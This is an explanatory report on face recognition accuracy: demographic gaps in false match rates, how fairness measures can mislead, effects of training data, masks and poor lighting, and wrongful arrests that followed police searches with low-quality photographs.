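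The ratio of 358 compares the two most extreme of 50 groups. Small groups give noisy estimates, and dividing one estimate by another adds to the noise. The ratio of 23 averages over many groups and ten algorithms, so it is a better guide to the usual size of the gap.

NIST lists several summary measures because each can mislead. One divides the worst group's FMR by the best group's. Another divides the worst by the geometric mean, which for four groups is the fourth root of the four rates multiplied together. A third is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For K groups with false match rates e₁ to e_K and an average rate ē, one version is

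G = K/(K − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2K²ē)

The double sum adds up the differences between every pair of groups. The result is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when all the false matches fall on one group. The table below applies the measures to three invented systems.

| System | False matches per million comparisons, by group | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
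| P | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 8 | 2.8 | 0.51 |
| Q | 1, 40, 40, 40 | 40 | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| R | 1,000 in every group | 1 | 1 | 0 |

System Q has a far higher worst-to-best ratio than P only because one group has an unusually low FMR, and Q is the more equal of the two by the Gini coefficient. System R scores perfectly on all three measures but is much worse than P and Q for every group. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) found this problem when they tested general-purpose AI models that accept both pictures and text. Some looked fair because they made many errors for every group. The face recognition company Paravision argues in *A Critical Choice* that buyers should look at the highest FMR of any group, and R would do badly by that measure. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) calls for testers to report differences and ratios between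 groups and, according to Öztürk and colleagues, does not specify a single score.

### Claims that the gaps are small

Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his company finds racial gaps of about 1.5 times. In the illustration with normal curves, at a threshold of 4, a ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a shift of about 0.1 standard deviations, and a ratio of 23 to a shift of about 0.8. A looser threshold would reduce the ratio of 23, but not to 1.5. Even at a threshold of 2, where one pair of strangers in 44 matches, a shift of 0.8 would produce about five times as many false matches.

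Errors in the test data might account for some of the disagreement. If a visa photograph has the wrong name on it, NIST's test can count a correct match as a false one, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries than others. They could noticeably inflate a rate of one in 15,000 but could hardly produce a rate of one in 50, because about 2% of the pairs labeled as different people would have to show the same person under two names. Klare's figure may be right for his company's algorithm and customers, but without published data nobody can check it against NIST's.

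Other defenders of the technology cite low rates of missed matches, or false non-matches. In 2020 the think tank ITIF argued in *The Critics Were Wrong* that the most accurate algorithms in NIST's test had no significant bias, noting that 17 of the best had false non-match rates of at most 0.49% for Black women and 0.85% for white men. An algorithm can have low rates like these and still make far more false matches for one group than another. If it gives one group higher similarity scores, both for photographs of the same person and for photographs of different people, it will miss fewer true matches in that group and make more false ones. Grother and colleagues cite a study led by the Florida Institute of Technology that found this pattern for African Americans in booking photographs.

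### *Gender Shades*

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, probably the best-known study of bias in face software. They tested commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's, and found far more mistakes for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. News reports treated the most quoted figure, an error rate of nearly 35%, as a finding about face recognition rather than guessing gender. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* correctly objects to this, as do Grother and colleagues.

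A program that guesses gender sorts a single photograph into one of two categories its developers chose. A recognition algorithm compares two photographs and has no categories for people. It could give two photographs of the same woman nearly identical embeddings even if the gender program labelled her a man in both, and it could falsely match two women whose gender that program guessed correctly. The error rate for guessing gender therefore does not measure how often recognition software will match strangers.

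*Gender Shades* bears indirectly on training data. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Microsoft quickly made its gender classification software much more accurate on Black women by balancing its training photographs. This is good evidence that unbalanced data can cause unequal errors in software that analyses faces, though gender classification is an easier task than recognition.

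### Equal numbers, unequal results

BUPT-Balancedface is a public training collection of about 1.3 million photographs with 7,000 people in each of four groups, which its makers label African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, used it to test whether equal numbers give equal errors. They first trained separate models on one group at a time. Each model then judged whether pairs of photographs from another collection, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), showed the same person. Guessing would score 50%. The results for ArcFace, averaged over five training runs, were:

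| Trained on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

Accuracy depended heavily on the training photographs. Accuracy on African faces was 27 points higher for the model trained on African faces than for the one trained on Asian faces. But models trained on African or Caucasian faces did better on Asian and Indian faces than models trained on Asian or Indian faces. Of the four training groups, African faces gave the most even results.

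The researchers then built 89 training sets, each with 18 photographs of each of 5,000 people, and varied the mix of groups. They measured bias as the variance of the four accuracy figures, which is 0 when all are equal. An equal mix gave a variance of 13.5. Raising the African share from 25% to 30% cut the variance to 8.2 and left average accuracy at 74.8%.

The improvement looks smaller in percentage points, with the gap between the best and worst groups falling from 9.0 to 7.6. Similar mixes also gave quite different variances, so some of the difference may be chance. The variance was 6.9 with 1,250 African and 1,750 Indian people and 1,000 from each other group, but 11.3 with 1,000 African and 2,000 Indian people.

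Accuracy was highest on Caucasian faces even when only a fifth of the people in the training data were Caucasian and two fifths were Indian. Something other than the number of Caucasian people in training might raise accuracy on them. The Caucasian test pairs might also have been easier, since accuracy on a fixed test set depends on which pairs it contains. The experiment does not directly measure unequal false match rates at a single threshold, which is the problem the British police have.

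Groups with equal numbers of people in a training set can also differ in other ways. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces in BUPT-Balancedface fill more of the picture than the African and Caucasian faces do, and more than the faces in the test collection. They also compared two ways of adding 12,500 photographs of one group: five more of each person already in the set, or ten each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of the same people raised accuracy more in all but one comparison, a difference that a count of people per group does not capture.

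### Balancing the test photographs

*What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (Wu and Bowyer, 2023) reports the same weakness in test collections. Wu and Bowyer found that varying the number of people and of photographs per person in a test hardly changed the scores. Pose, brightness, image quality and wrong identity labels mattered much more. In three collections that their makers had balanced by race, average brightness ranged from below 10 to above 220, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255.

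Wu and Bowyer built a collection, BA-test, from 177,227 photographs of 8,321 people. They kept only good-quality photographs of well-lit, near-frontal faces and removed those with doubtful identity labels. They then compared BA-test with Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), an earlier collection drawn from the same source. For each collection, they set the threshold by white men's false match rate and reported other groups' results at that threshold.

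| Group | False match rate in BFW, white men = 1 | False match rate in BA-test, white men = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 8 | 2.4 |
| Black men | 16 | 5 |
| Asian men | 23 | 10 |
| Indian men | 32 | 14 |
| Asian women | 53 | 16 |
| Indian women | 33 | 25 |
| Black women | 36 | 30 |

Better-controlled photographs reduced every ratio and cut the ratio for Asian women by more than two thirds. Uneven photographs can therefore make an algorithm look more biased than it is. But even with the better-controlled photographs, the false match rate for Black women was 30 times the rate for white men. Software estimated the race and sex of the people in BA-test, so some of them are probably in the wrong group.

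Wu and Bowyer also compared ArcFace networks of the same size trained on two public collections. At a very strict FMR, the network trained on MS1MV2 recognised Asian women 81.6% of the time and white men 97.1%. Training on Glint360K instead raised these figures to 90.0% and 98.8%. Changing only the training data, without trying to balance it, reduced the gap by almost half.

### Network design

Developers choose a type of neural network and its settings as well as the training data. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2022), Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues trained 29 types of network with different settings, in 355 runs, on sets of celebrity photographs with equal numbers of men and women. For each test photograph, they counted how many photographs of other people were closer to it in the embedding space than a photograph of the same person. They measured bias as the difference between the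 average counts for men and women.

Networks trained on the same photographs differed widely in bias, and their accuracy did not predict it well. Among reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error and bias was 0.11 on one collection and 0.29 on the other. Software then searched 729 possible designs, along with training settings, for models that were both accurate and low in bias. On the larger collection, the best design it found had an error of 3.66% and a bias score of 0.23, a small gain over the best standard design, which had an error of 3.56% and a bias score of 0.27.

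Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in network designs. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that design affects bias when the data stays the same. It cannot show that data matters less than design, because they did not vary the data in the same way. They also measured whether the right person ranks first, which is closer to measuring missed matches than false ones.

### Hair, beards and face shape

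Groups also differ in how people usually look in photographs. Long hair often hides part of a woman's face, which leaves the model fewer pixels to compare. Wu and Bowyer tested this effect by comparing only pairs of photographs in which almost the same area of face was visible. The gap between men's and women's scores for matching pairs shrank by 24% on average, and by 45% for Asian people.

For pairs of different people, which determine the false match rate, the gap between the sexes shrank by 27% for Black people but grew for Indian and white people. The percentage rise for white people was large because their original gap was tiny. When Wu and Bowyer also removed men with facial hair, the gaps in matching scores widened in all four groups. Beards seem to partly hide the effect of other differences between men and women on the scores, so correcting for one feature can expose the effect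 of another.

*A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021) covers 47 features, from hairstyle to accessories, in 3.3 million photographs. One of the two models it tested, FaceNet, did worse on people with fringes or wavy hair and better on bald people. It also did better on people with beards, perhaps because many men keep the same beard for years and the model learns to use it. An oval face made no significant difference. A square face seemed to help, but most people with square faces were men.

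Make-up is hard to study for the same reason. In those photographs, heavy make-up was correlated with being female and young, so a difference between people with and without it may reflect sex or age. Skin colour raises a similar problem because it is correlated with many other factors. Gwilliam and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Krishnapriya, Bowyer and others that found no evidence that darker skin itself causes more false matches.

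### Training on the hardest strangers

A method published in August 2026 targets the pairs of strangers with the highest scores. ArcFace compares each training photograph with directions that stand for whole people, but a system in use compares photographs with each other. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, add a second penalty that compares photographs directly. For a photograph x and another photograph p of the same person, it is

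loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(x, p)) / Σ e^(s·cos(x, y)) ]

where cos(x, p) is the similarity score of the two photographs, s is a scaling constant of 64, and the sum runs over photographs y of the same person and of selected strangers. In the version that worked most consistently, the strangers are the ten from the same ethnic group who score highest against x. Because the scores are exponents, a stranger who scores 0.1 higher than another gets about 600 times the weight. The training therefore pushes hardest on the few pairs that are closest to becoming false matches.

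The method gives more weight to each photograph from a group with fewer photographs. With four groups, a photograph from a group that supplies 10% of the images counts 2.5 times as much as it would in a balanced set. Developers need to know the ethnic group of everyone in the training set, but the finished system works without this information. That is an advantage over setting a separate threshold for each group, which forces the operator to ask people their ethnic group or guess it.

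The table shows the Gini coefficient for false matches on BFW, using the same threshold for everyone. The networks come in two sizes, and the second training set is larger than BUPT-Balancedface and deliberately unbalanced.

| Training set and network | Gini, ArcFace alone | Gini, new method | True matches found, ArcFace alone | True matches found, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, smaller network | 0.44 | 0.42 | 76.6% | 77.4% |
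| Balanced, larger network | 0.64 | 0.34 | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| Unbalanced, smaller network | 0.82 | 0.66 | 74.9% | 74.9% |

In the first column, the smaller network's Gini coefficient was about half as large with the balanced training set as with the unbalanced one. Using the larger network on the same balanced photographs raised the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.64. If the sizes of the two training sets made no difference, the change of network reversed about half of the improvement from balancing.

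Results on RFW, the collection that Gwilliam and colleagues used, are much weaker evidence. ArcFace had a Gini coefficient of 0.64 on RFW after both balanced and unbalanced training, and the new method lowered the balanced figure to 0.58. However, all the coefficients reported for RFW differ by multiples of about 0.06, as they would if there were around 11 false matches in total. The improvement is one such step, which is the change that moving a single false match from one group to another would produce.

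Linghu and colleagues also criticise comparing accuracy after giving each group its own best threshold. By that measure, the larger network looked fairer than the smaller one on RFW, but at a single threshold its false match rates differed more between groups. Many older studies of balanced data used the more flattering per-group thresholds.

### How much the data explains

Training data probably explains more of the gap in false match rates between regions than between the sexes. The regional gaps can shrink or reverse when the developer is in another country. The gap between men and women went in the same direction across the algorithms and photograph collections that NIST tested in 2019. If training data were the only cause, at least some developers' algorithms would probably have reversed that gap too.

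Public training collections everywhere may have too many men. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, an early and influential collection, 77.5% of the images show men. But according to Gwilliam and colleagues, researchers have balanced men and women in training and still found a gap between the sexes. The Notre Dame results suggest that differences in hairstyles, make-up and beards, which exist in many countries, account for some of this gap.

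The experiments used academic models, which are much less accurate than the best commercial ones, and the largest public training sets lack reliable labels for race. A gap that persists with 28,000 people in the training data might or might not close with millions. Companies that could test this do not usually publish their training data.

Successive versions of some companies' products show that the gaps can shrink. The Federation of American Scientists examined eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions to NIST. The ratios of false match rates between West Africans and Eastern Europeans, women and men, and old and young all fell over time in the products of Toshiba, Idemia and ROC. They rose in those of the Chinese company SenseTime, and the other four companies had mixed results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the successful companies used better photographs, a different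 training method or an adjustment to the scores.

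## Masks, glasses and poor light: faces unlike the training photographs

A model trained on plenty of photographs of every group can still fail when the pictures it is used on look different from those photographs. This is called distribution shift, and the face masks of 2020 are its clearest large-scale example in face recognition. Training adjusts the network only to separate the people in the training photographs. If none of them wears a mask, nothing in training makes the network handle masks well, but it will still turn a masked face into an embedding, and the software will still return a score.

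### NIST's test with drawn-on masks

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 verification algorithms that developers had submitted before mid-March 2020 without expecting NIST to run them on masked faces. Of the 6.2 million photographs in the test, about a million were good portraits from applications for US immigration benefits, and the rest were webcam pictures of travellers at the border. Software found landmarks on each traveller's face and drew a plain mask over it. The portraits had no masks, as when a border gate compares a masked traveller with an old passport photograph.

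The team varied the mask's shape (wide, or round like an N95 respirator), its colour (light blue or black) and how far it reached up the nose. For each algorithm, they kept the threshold that gave a false match rate of one in 100,000 on unmasked faces, as an operator who had not prepared for masks would.

Every algorithm missed more people when they wore masks. For the median algorithm, the false non-match rate (FNMR) rose about 10-fold with a wide mask below the nose, 25-fold with one in the usual position and 36-fold with one reaching almost to the eyes. The best algorithms missed 0.3% of bare faces and about 5% of those with the highest masks, which hid around 70% of the face. The table gives the FNMR of four companies' algorithms.

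| Algorithm | No mask | Wide blue, below nose | Wide blue, usual position | Wide blue, near eyes | Round blue, usual position | Wide black, usual position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Innovatrics | 0.6% | 5.4% | 22.1% | 31.2% | 11.1% | 19.1% |
| Neurotechnology | 1.0% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 44.6% | 18.3% | 48.9% |
| Idemia | 1.1% | 20.5% | 64.7% | 69.7% | 43.9% | 74.0% |

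The four algorithms differ by less than one percentage point on bare faces. With an ordinary mask, Deepglint's FNMR rose sixfold and Idemia's nearly sixtyfold, so a buyer could not have predicted from the bare-face results alone which system would keep working. Wide masks generally caused about twice as many misses as round ones, which cover less. Most algorithms did worse with black masks than with light blue ones, although Innovatrics did slightly better with black, and NIST does not know why colour matters.

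An operator's overall error rate also depends on how many people wear masks. If m is the share who do,

FNMR in use = (1 − m) × FNMR without masks + m × FNMR with masks

With the Innovatrics algorithm, a gate would wrongly reject about 6 of 1,000 bare-faced travellers. If 30% of them put on wide blue masks, the gate would reject about 70 with the same software and threshold. A second attempt, the usual remedy at a gate, helps travellers who blinked or looked away but may not help those still wearing masks.

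False matches became slightly rarer, usually by less than a factor of two. Some algorithms also failed to find a face or produce an embedding, so no comparison took place. NIST counted these failures as low scores, which raises the FNMR and lowers the FMR.

Drawn masks fit every face, have no pattern and cannot affect the camera. But a real black mask reflects little light, which may lead a camera to brighten the picture until the skin around the eyes loses detail. People wore real masks in the 2020 Biometric Technology Rally, a test of capture systems. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*, one camera failed to take an image in 6% of attempts with bare faces and 14% with masked ones. NIST's figures exclude failures of this kind.

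### Why masks separate some faces and draw others together

A simplified model explains both effects. Suppose a network's similarity score is the average of two similarities, one for the region around the eyes and one for the region around the nose and mouth. The threshold is 0.45.

| Pair of photographs | Eye region | Nose and mouth region | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, no masks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | Match |
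| Same person, one masked | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.40 | False non-match |
| Same person, both masked | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | Match |
| Strangers, no masks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | No match |
| Strangers, one masked | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.05 | No match |
| Strangers, both masked | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | False match |

When only one of the two photographs shows a masked face, half of the evidence that they show the same person is lost. Strangers' scores also fall a little, which fits the small drop in false matches. When both faces are masked, the network treats the masks as a shared facial feature, so two strangers score as similar. This account is simplified, because real networks mix information from all parts of the face throughout the embedding.

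Later in 2020, NIST drew masks on both photographs and found that most algorithms' false match rates rose to between 10 and 100 times their usual level at the same threshold (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*). Many algorithms also missed fewer true matches than when only one photograph was masked.

This matters when a system stores a masked face, for example when an airline photographs passengers at check-in and matches them again at the boarding gate. Suppose the gallery holds 300 passengers and someone who is not on the flight walks up. If the algorithm compares faces one by one at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100,000, the chance of a false match is 0.3%. If masks raise the FMR to 10 times that rate, the chance is 3%, and at 100 times it is 26%.

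### How far algorithms recovered

The November report added 65 algorithms that developers submitted after mid-March, this time knowing that NIST would test them on masks. Their median FNMR on masked faces was about 25% lower than that of the older algorithms. Some developers cut their masked error rates up to tenfold within months. NIST tests algorithms as sealed programs and could not see what had changed, but the rapid gains suggest that these developers had retrained their models on masked faces or changed how the models compared them.

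Even after this recovery, the best algorithms missed 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% of bare ones. Their accuracy on masked faces was about the same as the best accuracy on bare faces in mid-2017. Other new algorithms that missed fewer than 1% of bare faces missed 10% to 40% of masked ones. Wide masks caused about 1.5 times as many misses as round ones, down from twice as many. Many algorithms still had more trouble with black and red masks than with white and light blue ones.

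Two new algorithms, from Idemia and the Chinese company Pensees, kept roughly the same FMR whether neither, one or both photographs showed a mask. Idemia's earlier algorithm had missed nearly two thirds of people in ordinary wide masks. Ngan and colleagues sketch one design that could work this way, in which software first checks for a mask, then compares whole faces if both are bare and only the eye regions otherwise. In the simplified model above, comparing only the eye regions gives 0.8 for every pair of the same person and 0.1 for every pair of strangers. But the eye region holds less information than the whole face, so real scores for the two kinds of pair would overlap more.

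Accuracy on unmasked faces has improved a good deal since then. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the lowest FNMR on pairs of high-quality photographs fell threefold between 2020 and 2025. If accuracy on masked faces had improved at the same pace, the best algorithms would now miss about 1% to 2% of them, but that is an extrapolation. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), the slides from a June 2026 talk by the leader of NIST's tests, lists very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injury as remaining sources of error. Masks are not on that list, but the slides include covered faces among the conditions that limit accuracy. They also quote Apple's warning that its Face ID phone lock is more likely to accept a lookalike sibling when people use it with a mask.

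### Glasses, noise and poor light

Masks are one of many ways a face can differ from the training photographs. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), in which "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", presents a benchmark of 30 such changes. Twenty are faults in the picture, such as fog, blur, noise or an object in front of the face. Ten are changes in the person, such as age, expression, head position, make-up and glasses. The team used software to apply each change at five levels of severity to public collections, including the 6,000 pairs of photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild. They then tested 19 openly available models and three commercial services.

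The table gives accuracy on those pairs, averaged over the five levels. AdaFace, which adjusts the training margin to the quality of each photograph, had the highest average of the 19.

| Change | Average of 19 models | AdaFace | Lowest of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Brightness | 98.7% | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| Fringe and glasses | 97.2% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| Random blocks over the face | 93.2% | 98.4% | 86.1% |
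| Fog | 89.9% | 91.0% | 83.6% |
| Contrast | 89.2% | 99.1% | 83.8% |
| Out-of-focus lens | 86.9% | 87.3% | 79.7% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 72.6% | 87.1% | 59.5% |

Noise did the most damage. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, but a person can usually still recognise the face. Kang and colleagues suggest that the models rely too heavily on fine detail, which noise disrupts. Poor light also causes noise, because a camera in a dim room amplifies random variation along with the weak signal.

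Changing the brightness alone roughly doubled the average error, from 0.6% to 1.3%. Changing the contrast multiplied the original error by about 18. AdaFace hardly suffered from the change in contrast, so the weakness is not built into face recognition, but the models differ in too many ways to show that AdaFace's training method made the difference. A colour shift did almost no harm, but an out-of-focus lens produced some of the highest errors in the benchmark, even though Kang and colleagues describe faults in the camera's sensor and lens as nearly harmless.

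Adding glasses had a smaller effect, raising the average error nearly fivefold, to 2.8%, but the software always added a fringe at the same time. A fringe alone reduced accuracy in *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, so the glasses may account for only part of the increase. NIST says that reflections and eyeglasses can also, in principle, cause particular algorithms to match two strangers. Attackers design special frames to produce the same effect.

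The benchmark's figures for changes in the person need some caution. AdaFace scored between 96.5% and 96.8% on all eight changes to age, expression and head position, although opening the eyes would probably do less harm than ageing. Kang and colleagues made the changes with image-generating software. It may have altered each face slightly whatever the change, or sometimes failed, which would be a simpler explanation for the similar scores.

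The commercial services often failed at the first step, finding the face. On images with altered contrast, the Chinese service Aliyun rejected 35% of cases and was right in 99.8% of the others. Counting rejections as errors, its accuracy was 65%, against 79% for iFlytek and 95% for Tencent. With salt-and-pepper noise, Aliyun rejected every case. The researchers also chose the threshold that worked best for each service on each dataset. An operator cannot do this every time the weather changes, so the services might do worse in use.

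Face recognition software can now often match photographs that it once could not. For the June 2026 talk, Grother put a 2004 self-portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it using other pictures of himself and ten algorithms. Pictures taken in heavy shadow, with the head tilted 55 degrees, or with the head turned fully sideways returned the right person first with a high score. A picture in sunglasses did the same in a similar exercise with algorithms from about 2023. Three pictures remained hard to match. With one, the 2004 portrait was missing from the first 50 results. With another, one algorithm ranked it 15th, and with the third it ranked first but with a weak score. One person's photographs cannot give an error rate.

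### Exposure, skin tone and camera height

Poor light affects some people more than others. For example, according to NIST, false non-matches rise for some groups when lighting under-exposes dark skin or over-exposes fair skin, or when nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or short people.

A digital camera usually records brightness in 256 steps. If a well-exposed face covers 100 of them, the network receives gradual changes of shade that outline the cheekbones, eyelids and nose. Dark skin reflects less light, so when a dark-skinned person stands in front of a bright window, a camera that sets its exposure for the whole scene may record the face in only 20 steps near black. Brightening the picture afterwards spreads those steps further apart but does not restore the shades between them. On fair skin under a strong lamp, many pixels reach maximum brightness and become identical. In both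 cases the embedding depends less on the face and more on the lighting, so it ends up further from the embedding of a good passport photograph of the same person.

Under-exposure may help explain why NIST's 2019 tests found more missed matches on border photographs for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Ngan and colleagues note that a bright background sometimes under-exposes the faces in such pictures. Better lighting can reduce a difference that comes from exposure.

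Camera height affects the angle from which the camera sees a face. If a fixed camera is 1.5 metres above the floor and a tall traveller's eyes are at 1.75 metres, the camera sees the face from about 23 degrees below at a distance of 60 centimetres, but from only 7 degrees below at two metres. Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions in which face recognition should work, with limits of 5 degrees for nodding or turning the head and 8 degrees for tilting it sideways. The best algorithms can handle much larger angles, as the search for the 2004 portrait showed, but weaker ones may not.

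### Good photographs and kiosk photographs

Several of these faults occur together at self-service kiosks. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) added pictures from registered-traveller kiosks to NIST's search tests. The kiosks resemble cash machines, and their pictures were not originally meant for automatic face recognition. Many show a face cut off at the edge of the image or a head bent steeply down. Even the more accurate algorithms often had error rates above 20% on these pictures. With good portraits, the best failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches among 12 million people.

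Kiosk results have improved since then, but a gap remains. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the algorithm that was best on police booking photographs in March 2026 missed about one true match in 500 on those photographs, but about one in 30 when it compared kiosk pictures with visa photographs. The developer that reached 0.53% on kiosk pictures in September 2026 seems to have found a way to handle most such pictures, although companies rarely explain how.

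### Remedies and their limits

**Retraining.** The tenfold cut in masked error rates that some developers achieved in 2020 is the best evidence that a model can learn to handle a change it once handled badly. Developers can easily create training images by drawing masks on photographs they already have, or by darkening and blurring them. But they have to anticipate the change, and drawn masks may not prepare a model for how real ones affect a camera. Training can also fix one error and leave another. Some algorithms became better at recognising masked people but matched masked strangers to each other.

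Kang and colleagues suggest training on their altered pictures but did not test this. They tested ten models with existing defences, some of which train on deliberately disturbed images, and found little improvement. Software that restores damaged photographs helped with noise, especially for weaker models, but sometimes removed or changed details that the recognition model needed. Among the general-purpose AI models they tested that accept pictures, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was right on 98.98% of damaged pairs, while two open models did no better, or barely better, than guessing. All four scores in that test are multiples of 1/98, so the sample was probably only 98 pairs.

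An operator can benefit from other people's retraining by buying a newer algorithm. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave strong matches. Two from 2014 failed to match the photographs, and one gave a score so low that about half of all pairs of strangers would reach it. A new algorithm produces different embeddings and scores, so the operator has to reprocess the whole gallery and set a new threshold.

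Even light, a camera that moves to the height of the face and software that asks people to look up make photographs more like the ones the model was trained on. Based on NIST's figures, asking masked travellers to briefly pull the mask below the nose would have cut the median pre-pandemic algorithm's misses by about 60%. These measures need a cooperative person and an operator who controls the camera. They cannot improve a photograph that already exists, such as a nine-year-old passport picture or a frame from a shop's security camera.

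A system can measure the quality of a picture and refuse to compare it if it is too dark, blurred or small. This also prevents some false matches, because a network produces an embedding even from a picture with almost no face in it. Grother's slides show a 32 by 24 pixel image scoring high against a photograph of a different person, and false match rates rising as the head turns away from the camera. Raising the threshold gives only partial protection, because these conditions raise the similarity scores between different people.

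Refusing poor pictures also has drawbacks. The Aliyun service was almost always right on the pictures it accepted but failed a third of the time overall, so an operator should count refusals together with errors. If the cause is a badly lit camera, the refusals will also fall mostly on the people whose skin it exposes worst. At an airport, those travellers lose a few minutes while an officer checks their passports. An investigator with a single blurred picture of a suspect can't ask for another, and has to choose between searching with a poor picture and not searching at all.

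## Wrongful arrests after searches with poor photographs

In 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, had only poor pictures of a suspect. A face recognition search with those pictures led to the arrest of the wrong man, Robert Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. He is suing with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) is the fullest account of the case and gives his side.

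### From a restaurant camera to a cell

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning an employee showed an officer the security footage, and the officer photographed it twice with his phone, apparently from a computer screen. The photographs show the suspect at low resolution, with his face partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Photographing a screen adds glare, distorts colours and loses detail, so the photographs were probably worse than the footage.

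The restaurant's manager told the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer. O'Connell searched booking photographs and the county's sex offender registry without success, then sent a bulletin with pictures of the suspect to nearby agencies. The ACLU believes that he sent the phone photographs, although he had the footage itself. On 15 December James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, replied that he had run the pictures through face recognition software. In his notes O'Connell described the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU alleges that Walters did not mention any other candidates, their scores or the quality of the pictures.

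The original complaint, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), identified the system as FACES, which the Pinellas County sheriff runs for agencies across Florida. In 2022, FACES held more than 38.5 million images, including booking photographs and Florida driving licences. The amended complaint drops the sheriff as a defendant and does not identify the system.

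O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. As Dillon remembers the call, O'Connell replied that he was looking at Dillon's booking photograph and the footage and was convinced they showed the same man.

In January another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had been busy that night and had not seen or heard the whole encounter between the man and the girl. Police never showed the photographs to the girl. Two days after the manager picked Dillon, an analyst reported that number plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. The suspect had apparently ordered his food online, so McDonald's may have held his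 contact or payment details, but the ACLU believes that police never asked for them.

The case file has no entries for the next six months. On 31 July 2024 O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant, citing the 93% match and the manager's choice. He left out the number plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance to his home and the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

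Deputies arrested Dillon in front of his wife on 26 August, on a charge of luring a child, and held him overnight. He paid $1,500 and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charge on 24 October, after his lawyer gave them evidence that he was at work on the day of the incident, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

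### Arrests in Detroit and Tennessee

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a face recognition search with security footage from a shop. The software searched about 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026). A Michigan State Police examiner chose the candidate with the ninth-highest score, an out-of-date driving licence photograph of Williams. A witness then picked him from a photo line-up, and police held him for about 30 hours. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, the ACLU of Maryland reports.

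Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail after her arrest in July 2025 at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota. She has since sued, and her lawyers allege that the North Dakota police treated a face recognition result as probable cause without corroborating evidence, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026). Probable cause is the reasonable ground for suspicion that American police need to arrest someone.

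### How a search picks an innocent person

The software may have worked as designed in these cases, because a search without a threshold still ranks somebody else's face first when the culprit is not in the gallery.

Suppose police search for 1,000 culprits, set no minimum similarity score and look only at the highest-ranked face each time. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the results depend on things the officer cannot see.

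| Photographs | Culprits in the gallery | Top face is the culprit | Top face is somebody else | Share of top faces that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 594 | 406 | 59% |
| Poor | 600 | 420 | 580 | 42% |
| Poor | 300 | 210 | 790 | 21% |

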